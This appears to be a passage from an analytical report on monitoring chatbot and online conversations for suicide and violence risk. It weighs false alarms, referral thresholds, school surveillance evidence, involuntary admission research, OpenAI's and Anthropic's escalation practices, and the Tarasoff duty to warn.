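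The benefits are also uncertain. Most of the evidence on the two treatments comes from people who sought help in an emergency department, often after an attempt. If the calls worked half as well for people flagged by software, the PPV needed for attempts would double to 1.6%. Ross and colleagues also left out harms such as stigma in primary care because they had no data on them. That may be reasonable for a phone call from a clinic, but we can't use their thresholds for a police visit, where most of the harm isn't financial.

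### Facebook's referrals to emergency services

Facebook began sending emergency services to users long before chatbots were popular. Facebook (2018) described a classifier that scored posts and their comments for signs of suicidal thinking. Trained staff read the high-scoring posts and decided whether to show the user support resources. If the user seemed to be in imminent danger, a reviewer could contact local police, according to Advisory Board (2019).

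The first versions of Facebook's suicide-risk model had trouble with people who joked that homework made them want to kill themselves. Facebook (2018) later said the model had caught too many harmless posts to be a useful filter for reviewers. Friends' comments helped a good deal. "Are you OK?" suggested that people who knew the user were worried, and "Tell me where you are" suggested an emergency. A monitor for private chatbot conversations lacks this signal, which was one of Facebook's best.

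MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reported that the programme led to 3,500 reports to emergency responders in its first year, about ten a day, excluding Europe, where Facebook had not deployed the system. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2026), says it made over 19,000 referrals across Facebook and Instagram in 2025, about 52 a day. It is now building a way to make such referrals from conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI.

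These numbers show how often the company raised an alarm, but not how often it was right. Meta's announcement doesn't give the share of people whom responders found in danger, the share hospitalised, or the number alive a month later. A New York Times review of four police reports suggested that the programme did not always work as intended, but four cases can't establish an error rate. The public still can't estimate B or C for this response, even after eight years and tens of thousands of referrals.

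### Monitoring in schools

American schools provide more evidence, though much of it comes from journalists' records requests. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell software that scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices. At Gaggle, human reviewers check what the algorithm flags before alerting the school. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle covers about six million students. The table combines its figures with those in Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025).

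| School district | Period | Gaggle alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | Over 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students, a tenth of the district | Many serious, many false, no count of either |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 1 school year | Close to 1,000, of which 281 concerned suicide | No measure of effectiveness |
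| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalization cases |

In Lawrence, the PPV was a little over a third, even though Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to remove mistakes first. The alerts also covered other problems, such as suspected nudity, so this isn't the PPV for suicide alerts alone. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that is right, it may have done a lot of good despite the false alarms.

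The best evidence that such software saves lives is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compared 65 American counties where schools had kept using GoGuardian's suicide monitor with 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with the monitor. The difference remained after adjustment for demographics and region.

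An effect of that size would be surprising. In the model by Ross and colleagues, follow-up calls cut suicide attempts by 17% among those who received them. The response to each alert would have to work extremely well for the software to cut deaths by 26% among all young people in a county, including those who never wrote anything alarming on a school laptop. Schools that buy a monitor may also hire more counsellors or run other prevention programmes, which could account for some of the difference. The study says that causal inferences are limited, but GoGuardian (2025) presents the finding as part of a "proven track record" of helping to save lives.

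A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Bryan and Lurye, found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from the programs. According to an essay in Time, nobody has documented how often the programs miss students at risk, how schools and police respond, or whether flagged students get care.

### What a false alarm costs the user

Many false alarms in schools led to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. A student in Vancouver was called to the principal's office over a mildly violent scene in her short story. She was glad the school was being careful but thought calling her in was "a bit much". A mistaken alert may even help some students. A counsellor in the same district told Bryan and Lurye that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she might not otherwise have met.

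A severe response to a misread message can do lasting damage. In Tennessee in 2023, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl had typed to friends in a school chat. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, who arrested her that morning. She spent the night in a cell, her mother told Lurye, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But a company that sends an alert can't control how the recipient responds, so it should include the likely response when it estimates C.

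Some users write less when they know they are being monitored. One Oklahoma student was so disturbed to learn about Gaggle that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A Vancouver counsellor said the software was good at catching suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. Withdrawal like this would make a conversation monitor catch a smaller share of the people at risk. If a quarter of them stopped confiding in a chatbot, a monitor that caught 80% of those who did confide would catch only 60% of the whole group. Those who stopped confiding would also lose any help the chatbot had been giving them. No company seems to have published an estimate of how many users withdraw.

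Monitoring can also give students a way to ask for help. A former superintendent near Seattle described a student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who deliberately used the monitoring software Gaggle to reach staff. This worked because the student knew staff were reading and trusted them. But in Durham, North Carolina, Gaggle alerted officials to something private that a student had disclosed after a teacher promised confidentiality. An advocate reported that another alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The school board stopped using the software in 2023.

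Storing flagged text is also risky. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about suicide, abuse or sexuality. If a monitor wrongly flags a user's chat and the text is kept, a similar leak could harm that user long after a reviewer has dismissed the alert.

### Alerts to parents

A call to a relative may go better than the invented values suggest. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had recently received an alert from MMGuardian, an app that scans children's phones. Of these parents, 32% hadn't known of a possible risk before the alert. Many felt nervous and sad, and some blamed themselves, but 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child. Parents commonly reacted by telling their child they loved them and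 asking to hear more.

These results provide little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert. They also surveyed only the parents, and a teenager whose father has read their messages may not agree that the two of them are closer. Burke and colleagues note that young people often have a bad experience when their parents learn of such thoughts, and that fear of being sent to hospital is one reason they keep quiet.

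In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers whose accounts they supervise discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. Staff read every flagged chat first, and they alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. That seems defensible if most parents react as Burke's did, but much less so for a teenager whose parents are the source of the distress.

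### Involuntary admission

A police visit can end in a hospital admission that the person doesn't want. Polk County had about one involuntary hospitalization case for every seven Gaggle alerts. The best recent study suggests that admission, though meant to keep people safe, can make some of them less safe.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied people whom emergency doctors evaluated for involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. As in Stockholm, simply comparing admitted and released patients would be misleading, so the study compared patients according to which doctor they happened to see. The next available doctor usually takes the case, and some doctors admit much more readily than others. Doctors near the strict end admitted 93% of the people they evaluated,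 while those near the lenient end admitted 64%. If strict and lenient doctors see similar patients, differences in the patients' later outcomes should reflect the effect of admission.

This method measures the effect only on "judgment calls", people whom some doctors would admit and others would release. They made up about 43% of the 16,630 evaluations. The table shows the estimates per 1,000 such people over the next three months.

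| Outcome | If released | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 11 | 21 |
| Charge for a violent crime | 33 | 59 |

Admission nearly doubled the harms it was meant to prevent. The researchers found that it also reduced people's earnings and led some to enter homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year, without noticeably improving their use of outpatient care or medication. If a response like this also harmed the true cases among these patients, B in the threshold rule would be negative, and even a PPV of 100% could not justify the response.

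The result depends on the assumptions that patients are matched with doctors more or less at random and that the emergency doctor affects later outcomes only through the decision to admit. deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, calls the analysis irresponsible and wants it retracted. Emanuel and colleagues tested the first assumption and found no clear relationship between patients' recorded traits and how strict their doctor was. The second assumption is impossible to prove, but it is plausible because different doctors treat patients once they are on the ward.

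The study covers one county, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary. It can't show how admission affects people whom every doctor would admit, and admission may well save lives in that group. The researchers also had too few cases referred by the police to draw conclusions about them, and those are the cases most like a monitor's referrals (Liberty Street Economics, *A Danger to Self and Others*, 2025).

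Doctors often admit borderline patients because they are averse to risk and fear liability, according to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025). Chatbot companies have a similar incentive. A family may sue over a suicide the monitor missed, but the company may never hear about a user harmed by a needless admission.

### Reviewers and responders

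Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, which is known as alarm fatigue. At a PPV of 7.5%, a reviewer reads about 12 false alarms for every real case. If a monitor has 80% sensitivity and the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real cases it flags, the two together catch only 72% of real cases. Lowering the alert threshold to catch more people can therefore backfire, because it gives reviewers more alerts to read.

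Review workload alone may rule out some designs. In the earlier example of 10 million users, the monitor with 95% specificity raised about 511,000 alerts a week for present suicidal intent. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, whereas 46 would be enough with 99.9% specificity.

Schools have faced this problem on a smaller scale. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* that Lawrence's superintendent apologised to staff soon after Gaggle's launch and said insufficient training had left them overwhelmed. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors. A school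 or company estimating a monitor's benefit should compare it with what else the money could buy.

Crisis lines and police forces also have limited capacity. Even with 99.9% specificity, the monitor in the example would raise about 22,000 alerts a week, more than Meta's referrals in all of 2025. If a company passed them all on, officers checking on people who were fine would be unavailable to help people in danger, and callers to a busy crisis line would wait longer. C therefore depends on the number of referrals. One needless referral on a quiet night takes a police force an hour or so, but thousands in the same week could delay help for someone in danger. Neither Facebook's published figures nor the school data measure these delays.

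### Missed cases

When a monitor misses someone, that person loses the help they would have received. The loss is large if a phone call would have stopped an attempt, and close to zero if the only response would have been a hotline number that the person already had and didn't want to call. Designers should therefore compare a false alarm with the chance that their response would have prevented the death, rather than with the death itself. Those who say that a missed suicide is infinitely worse than a false alarm leave out that chance.

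A missed case can also leave someone worse off than if there had been no monitor, because parents, teachers or therapists who trust the software may assume that anyone it doesn't flag is fine. In the report's opening example, 2 of the 893 unflagged people were true cases, a risk of 0.2% instead of 1%. The lower risk is some reassurance, but not enough reason to stop watching for warning signs.

Suppose parents would notice the danger in 40 of 100 true cases on their own. They buy a monitor that catches 30 of the 100, relax, and notice only 7 of the other 70. The parents and the monitor together find 37, fewer than the parents would have found alone. With a monitor that catches 80, the total would rise even if parents relaxed this much. False reassurance is therefore most dangerous with weak monitors, and buyers can't easily tell which ones are weak. Herold's *Privacy Group Cautions Schools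 on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (2021) quotes the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as finding no independent evidence that school monitoring systems could accurately identify suicidal students.

Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue in *Pokorny's complaint*, as Spittal and colleagues do, that services should give every patient adequate care instead of relying on risk ratings. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to respond well to distress in every conversation, flagged or not. That would limit the damage from missed cases and cost very little per user.

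### Who bears the errors

An overall PPV can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the base rate is 1% and the monitor has 80% sensitivity for everyone. Its specificity is 95% for most users but 90% for the fifth of users who write in a particular dialect. The overall PPV is about 12%, but the PPV is 14% for the majority and 7.5% for the dialect speakers. If responding to a flag does more good than harm only when the PPV is above 10%, a company that checked only the overall figure would think its response was justified, even though it would be doing more harm than good to the dialect speakers.

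Language is an obvious source of such differences. Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it had less training data in some languages than in others, and tried to fill the gap by transferring what its models had learned from languages with more data. It didn't publish error rates by language. The direction of the error also matters. A monitor that doesn't recognize a dialect's slang for suicide will miss speakers of that dialect who are at risk, rather than flag them too often.

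Diagnosis may matter as much. People with long-standing suicidal thoughts can trigger repeated alerts even when stable, and they are more likely to have had a bad experience of involuntary treatment, so false alarms could be both more frequent and more harmful for them. Someone with psychosis might also take a message about monitoring as confirmation of a paranoid belief. These concerns are plausible, but the monitor evaluations discussed so far were not designed to measure them.

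There is some evidence that monitoring in schools harms some groups of students more than others. Documents that Vancouver released showed that alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school officials. The EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against this software, says that it often disproportionately targets minority and LGBTQ youth. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that most of the companies publish little or no information about their error rates or what they do about bias, so it is hard to check how general the pattern is.

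## How AI companies escalate flagged conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published part of what they do after a monitor flags a conversation. Both handle suicide risk differently from threats against other people. A suicidal user may see a helpline number, and on ChatGPT a parent or friend may also get a message. If a user seems to be planning an attack, staff can report them to the police.

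### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say a chatbot guided him to the decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also alleged that the flags had risen from two or three a week to more than 20, and that nobody ended the chats or alerted the family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

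If the parents' account is right, the software detected the danger and nobody acted on it. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2025, it mentioned human review only for users planning to harm others. For self-harm, it relied on supportive replies, referrals to helplines and automatic blocking of unsafe answers. OpenAI had therefore published no process for sending self-harm flags to a human reviewer, however high they scored, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't have changed that.

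### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to their teenager's but can't read the chats. If the automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, sharing only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026, parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

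The best outside test of these alerts is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. No parent account received an alert for these new accounts. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

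A dozen or so accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to make a high alert rate unlikely. If each of 13 accounts had a one-in-five chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting no alerts would be only about 5%.

The institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a teenager's messages are. Reviewers may instead have suspected that someone who raised suicide immediately on a new account was testing the system, or wanted more context before alarming a family. But a teenager who first opens ChatGPT during a crisis will also have a new account. If the system works like a running total, it needs a separate threshold for single messages, for the same reason that the cumulative score in Mark's example did.

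### Trusted Contact

Adults can now arrange a similar alert for themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company began rolling out in May. It works as follows:

1. The user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role. They have a week to accept, and if they decline, the user can choose someone else.
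3. A monitor detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact. It encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. It asks them to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It contains no chat details or transcript.

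A false alarm should do less harm here than a call to a relative the user didn't choose, because the user agreed to the arrangement in advance, presumably at a calmer time, and can leave out anyone who would make things worse. The limited message also protects users such as a novelist who doesn't want a friend to read a draft. But the friend can't tell from the message whether the user described a plan for tonight or an old memory, so they have to ask.

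The one-hour target is sensible because suicidal intent can rise and fade quickly. Even a message sent promptly helps only if the contact is awake and looks at their phone.

Telling the user before the review gives them a chance to contact their friend themselves. It also gives someone who doesn't want help a chance to stop typing or delete the contact, which users can do at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain whether deleting the contact at that point would stop the message.

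Coverage is probably the main limitation, because people who are isolated or ashamed may never name a trusted contact. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users have enrolled or how many messages it has sent. But even low enrolment would create a lot of work for reviewers. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If OpenAI's older estimate of 0.15% still holds, about 1.5 million of them show signs of suicidal intent each week. If 1% of that group had a trusted contact, reviewers would have 15,000 real cases a week. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about 31 people, not counting false alarms.

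OpenAI could find out fairly easily whether the messages help. It can already reach both people, so it could ask the contact whether they got in touch with the user, and ask the user whether they were glad to hear from the contact.

### Self-harm and the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. This still seems to be its policy for adults. When OpenAI explained its police referrals in April 2026, it mentioned only harm to others. In its description of Trusted Contact, OpenAI says ChatGPT may encourage a user to call emergency services, but doesn't mention calling them itself. However, OpenAI didn't repeat the 2025 statement in either document, and that statement was worded to describe its practice at the time, without committing to continue it.

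The statement also never fully covered teenagers. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

OpenAI's policy of keeping the police out of most self-harm cases is defensible, given the evidence that police visits and involuntary admission can harm people. But OpenAI has no published way to send help to an adult who has no trusted contact and ignores the helpline. Meta, by contrast, plans to refer chatbot users to emergency services.

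### Anthropic's helpline banner

Anthropic's published procedure for self-harm mostly ends with showing the user the banner. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the user can choose a helpline or spend about five minutes making a safety plan with Koko, a mental health non-profit. Neither the helplines nor Koko can see the conversation, and ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account. The company says it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it.

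This is a reasonable trade-off for such a mild response. The banner also appears when a user asks how to help someone else in distress, a case that an instrument rating only the user's own risk would miss. But after it appears, it doesn't return for about two hours. A person's intent can rise sharply in that time, and any new offer of help then has to come from Claude's replies.

Anthropic's published protocol doesn't specify who handles concerns raised outside automated detection or what those people can do, and it doesn't mention messages to relatives, therapists or the police. Anthropic also doesn't describe anything like parental alerts. It requires users to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

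### Tumbler Ridge

The procedures for violence drew far more attention after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, in June 2025, the suspect had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

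OpenAI banned the account that month. Its rule was to call the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The attack on 10 February 2026 killed eight people and injured at least 25. The 18-year-old suspect died at the scene.

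OpenAI may have correctly applied its rule as written, since the attack came about eight months after the ban. But the rule was poorly suited to planned violence, which can take months to develop. Guldimann and Meloy's watch-and-warning approach has a category for people who aren't about to attack but whom a team should keep reviewing. OpenAI's procedure apparently had no such category, and the ban ended OpenAI's monitoring of the account. After police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

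It isn't clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew the suspect, having visited the home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. An HCR-20 assessor would normally try to get both this history and the chats, but the police had only the history and OpenAI had only the chats. A report in June 2025 might have made both look more serious, or it might have led to one more visit.

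Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. We know about this account because its owner became the suspect in a mass shooting. OpenAI hasn't said how many other users wrote similar things that month, were banned and never hurt anyone. Calling the police about all of them would have been an obvious choice if there were three, but much harder to justify if there were 30,000. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes, but a company can't do this well without a rough idea of how many such users there are.

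### The new referral criteria

O'Leary wrote in the 26 February letter that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months earlier. Under the new criteria, a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

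Looser criteria will catch more attackers but also more people who would never have attacked. Suppose 1,000 users reach detailed review and ten of them would attack someone, which is a generous assumption. Under a strict rule, the company refers 20 people to police, including four of the ten. Under a flexible rule, it refers 200, including eight. The flexible rule catches twice as many attackers, but its PPV is 4% instead of 20%, and police visit 192 people needlessly instead of 16. Many would accept this to prevent mass shootings, but it would be harder to accept if most of the cases were angry outbursts.

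According to OpenAI, automated tools flag an account, and trained staff then read the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. The few cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to an in-depth investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI says it notifies the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others.

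The phrase "structured criteria" suggests structured professional judgment. The table compares OpenAI's process with an assessment using the HCR-20.

| | HCR-20, Version 3 | OpenAI's in-depth investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | 20 published factors | Unpublished |
| Evidence | Interviews, observation, records and informants | Chats and account activity, plus unspecified "additional context" |
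| Assessor | Usually a psychologist or psychiatrist | Trained staff, with outside experts for difficult cases |
| Final decision | The assessor's judgement, without a formula | Flexible criteria, method unpublished |
| Result | A formulation, scenarios and a plan to manage the risk | A decision about a ban or a police referral |
| Published research on accuracy | A large literature | None apparent |

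Both processes are based on the idea that trained people should consider set factors and then use judgement. But OpenAI's description would also fit a scored checklist with a cut-off, which would make its process closer to an actuarial instrument. The more important difference is that a clinician who is worried about Mark can arrange treatment and evening phone calls, whereas OpenAI can mostly only restrict his access or tell someone else.

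OpenAI could publish some evidence about its reviewers without helping attackers. Two reviewers could separately rate the same 200 cases, and the company could report how often they agreed, as researchers did with counsellors and crisis chats. The disagreement over the Tumbler Ridge account suggests that the agreement rate would be worth knowing.

### More than 200 referrals

When OpenAI disclosed how many referrals it made to police in the third quarter of 2026, it said the referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific victim, how many led to arrests, or whether the total had risen since the previous quarter.

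OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

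If the accusation is true, this referral may well have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies matter because a message can mean something different if the chatbot had suggested a story or encouraged an angry user. The dates imply that he was in custody by about 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter.

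### Ending the chat

OpenAI also announced a milder response to violent talk. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said in late October that it would begin rolling out the new safeguards within weeks.

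Fixation is also one of the TRAP-18's warning behaviours. The preoccupation should be accompanied by a decline in the person's life, but ChatGPT can usually detect only the preoccupation, which a crime writer or a history student may share. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs it will use. The company says it is still working out how to recognise them reliably.

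Ending a chat by mistake does little harm, since the writer only has to start another. The benefit is less certain. Ending the chat stops ChatGPT from feeding an obsession, which may be worthwhile if long exchanges make its replies less safe. But it also cuts off a conversation in which ChatGPT might have calmed the person down, and the user can switch to a different chatbot that has no record of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI could test this by comparing what users write in the month after it ends their chats with what similar users write in the month after ChatGPT tries to calm them.

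### Anthropic's reports to police

Anthropic reported at least two users to American police in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.

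The second case began on 26 September, when a woman in Florida allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), automated monitoring picked up the messages and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge for making a written threat. She told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

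Neither case shows whether Anthropic's reviewers judge danger well. The man may have been joking, or he may have said he was because the police had called. The woman was charged over the message itself, so her arrest shows that she probably wrote it, not that she would have attacked anyone. A company that counted arrests as correct predictions of violence would overstate its PPV.

The delay in the San Francisco report is also puzzling, because more than three days passed between the message and the call to the police. A spokesperson told a local newspaper that the process had worked as intended. Anthropic may not have detected the message until Monday, or its staff may have spent the weekend investigating. Either way, the process was slow for a case in which a man claimed to have a rifle and a target.

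According to The American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the messages, citing internal policy. This protected the user's privacy, but officers had to judge the threat from the company's description of it. An assessor would want the exact wording, because a joke and a plan can sound alike when summarized.

In a third case, reported in early December by Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), a man threatened, apparently in jest, to blow up Anthropic's headquarters after growing frustrated with Claude's answers. The report doesn't establish whether Anthropic alerted the police.

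In two of these three cases, the threat was against Anthropic. Its reviewers may call the police sooner about threats to the company's own staff than about threats to a stranger. Anthropic also follows some people over time through what it calls a "person-of-interest process", which it says helps it catch escalation early. That sounds much more like threat assessment than a one-off decision to ban someone does. It isn't clear whether Anthropic also follows users who threaten people outside the company.

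Anthropic's written policies give it broad discretion to share personal data with police. Its privacy policy allows this when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its policy on government requests is narrower and requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless Anthropic believes that an emergency could cause imminent physical harm or death and that sharing the information without delay may avert it. The privacy policy doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and its phrase "any person" could include a suicidal user, although Anthropic hasn't described reporting anyone for that reason. Brinsa's main complaint is that these documents set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

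### Denominators and outcomes

A count of referrals measures only how often a company contacted the police. If officers found real danger in 100 of OpenAI's 200 cases, the PPV of a referral would be 50%, and if they found it in two, the PPV would be 1%. Either PPV is compatible with everything OpenAI has published. The table lists the figures that would help most.

| Missing figure | What it would help to estimate |
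|---|---|
| Users monitored and conversations flagged | How often the monitor raises an alert |
| Flagged cases that reviewers dismiss | How many false alarms staff catch before anyone else hears about them |
| Referrals in which police find a weapon, a plan or a person in danger | The PPV of a referral |
| Serious attacks by users whom the company did not refer | Sensitivity |
| Arrests, injuries and other harm after mistaken referrals | The cost of a false alarm |

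Even with all these figures, nobody could tell how often a police visit had prevented an attack and how often the person had never intended one. A weapon is better evidence of intent than an angry message, but many Americans own guns and will never attack anyone.

Missed cases are easier to count than prevented ones, at least for violence. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account after the police had named the attacker. It could run the same search after every mass attack with a named suspect, and report how many suspects had used ChatGPT, how many the monitor had flagged and how many the company had referred to the police. The search would miss some attackers who used false names, but it would give a first rough estimate of the monitor's sensitivity.

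This is much harder for suicide, because most deaths never make the news. A company would probably need a follow-up study of consenting users instead.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company plans to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to publishing any of the figures in the table.

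## When telling others is justified: consent, confidentiality and the duty to warn

The fifth premise is that telling others about a flagged conversation is justified. Accuracy matters here too, since a company can't justify calling the police about someone who is almost certainly harmless. But even when an alert is correct, telling others may be unjustified, because the user may have confided in the chatbot assuming nobody else would find out. Therapists have faced this problem for decades, and much of the American law on when they may or must tell others stems from a murder in California.

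### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969, according to the later lawsuit, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help get him committed. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

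Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist has a duty to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, notify the police or do something else. The court ruled that the parents could sue these therapists for failing to warn, but it did not find that they had been negligent.

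The reasoning works as an argument with four premises:

1. The therapist has a special relationship with the patient. Without one, people normally have no legal duty to control someone else's conduct or warn others about it.
2. The therapist can foresee a serious danger.
3. There is an identifiable victim.
4. A warning could help that person.

If all four are true, the victim's safety outweighs the patient's confidentiality. The therapist should still be discreet and disclose only what is needed to protect the victim.

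### From therapists to chatbot companies

A chatbot company's relationship with a user is weaker than a therapist's with a patient. The company hasn't examined the user, doesn't treat them and may not know their name. The court found that the campus police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, and therefore no duty to warn her, even though they had held him in custody and knew why the psychologist was worried. Since custody didn't create such a relationship, having a user's email address and subscription probably doesn't either.

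The best reply is that companies have made the relationship closer than this suggests. They build chatbots that remember users and invite them to confide, scan the messages for danger, and can cut users off. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante points out that the law obliges banks to report certain transactions and health professionals to report serious threats, and argues that AI companies shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting either. The argument is strongest once an employee has read the messages and concluded that the user is dangerous. The company then has information that the possible victim lacks, and not having a therapist's licence seems a poor reason to withhold it.

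Justice Mosk wanted to limit the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he thought predictions were too unreliable for a court to rule that a therapist should have made one. Under his version, a chatbot company could have a duty if a reviewer concluded that a user was likely to be violent, but not on the basis of a classifier's score alone. That limit seems sensible, except that a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers.

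Foreseeing the danger is much harder for a company. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult but called needless warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. It reasoned that a warning harms the patient far less than confinement would. This is equivalent to the threshold rule, because it weighs a small harm against a large benefit.

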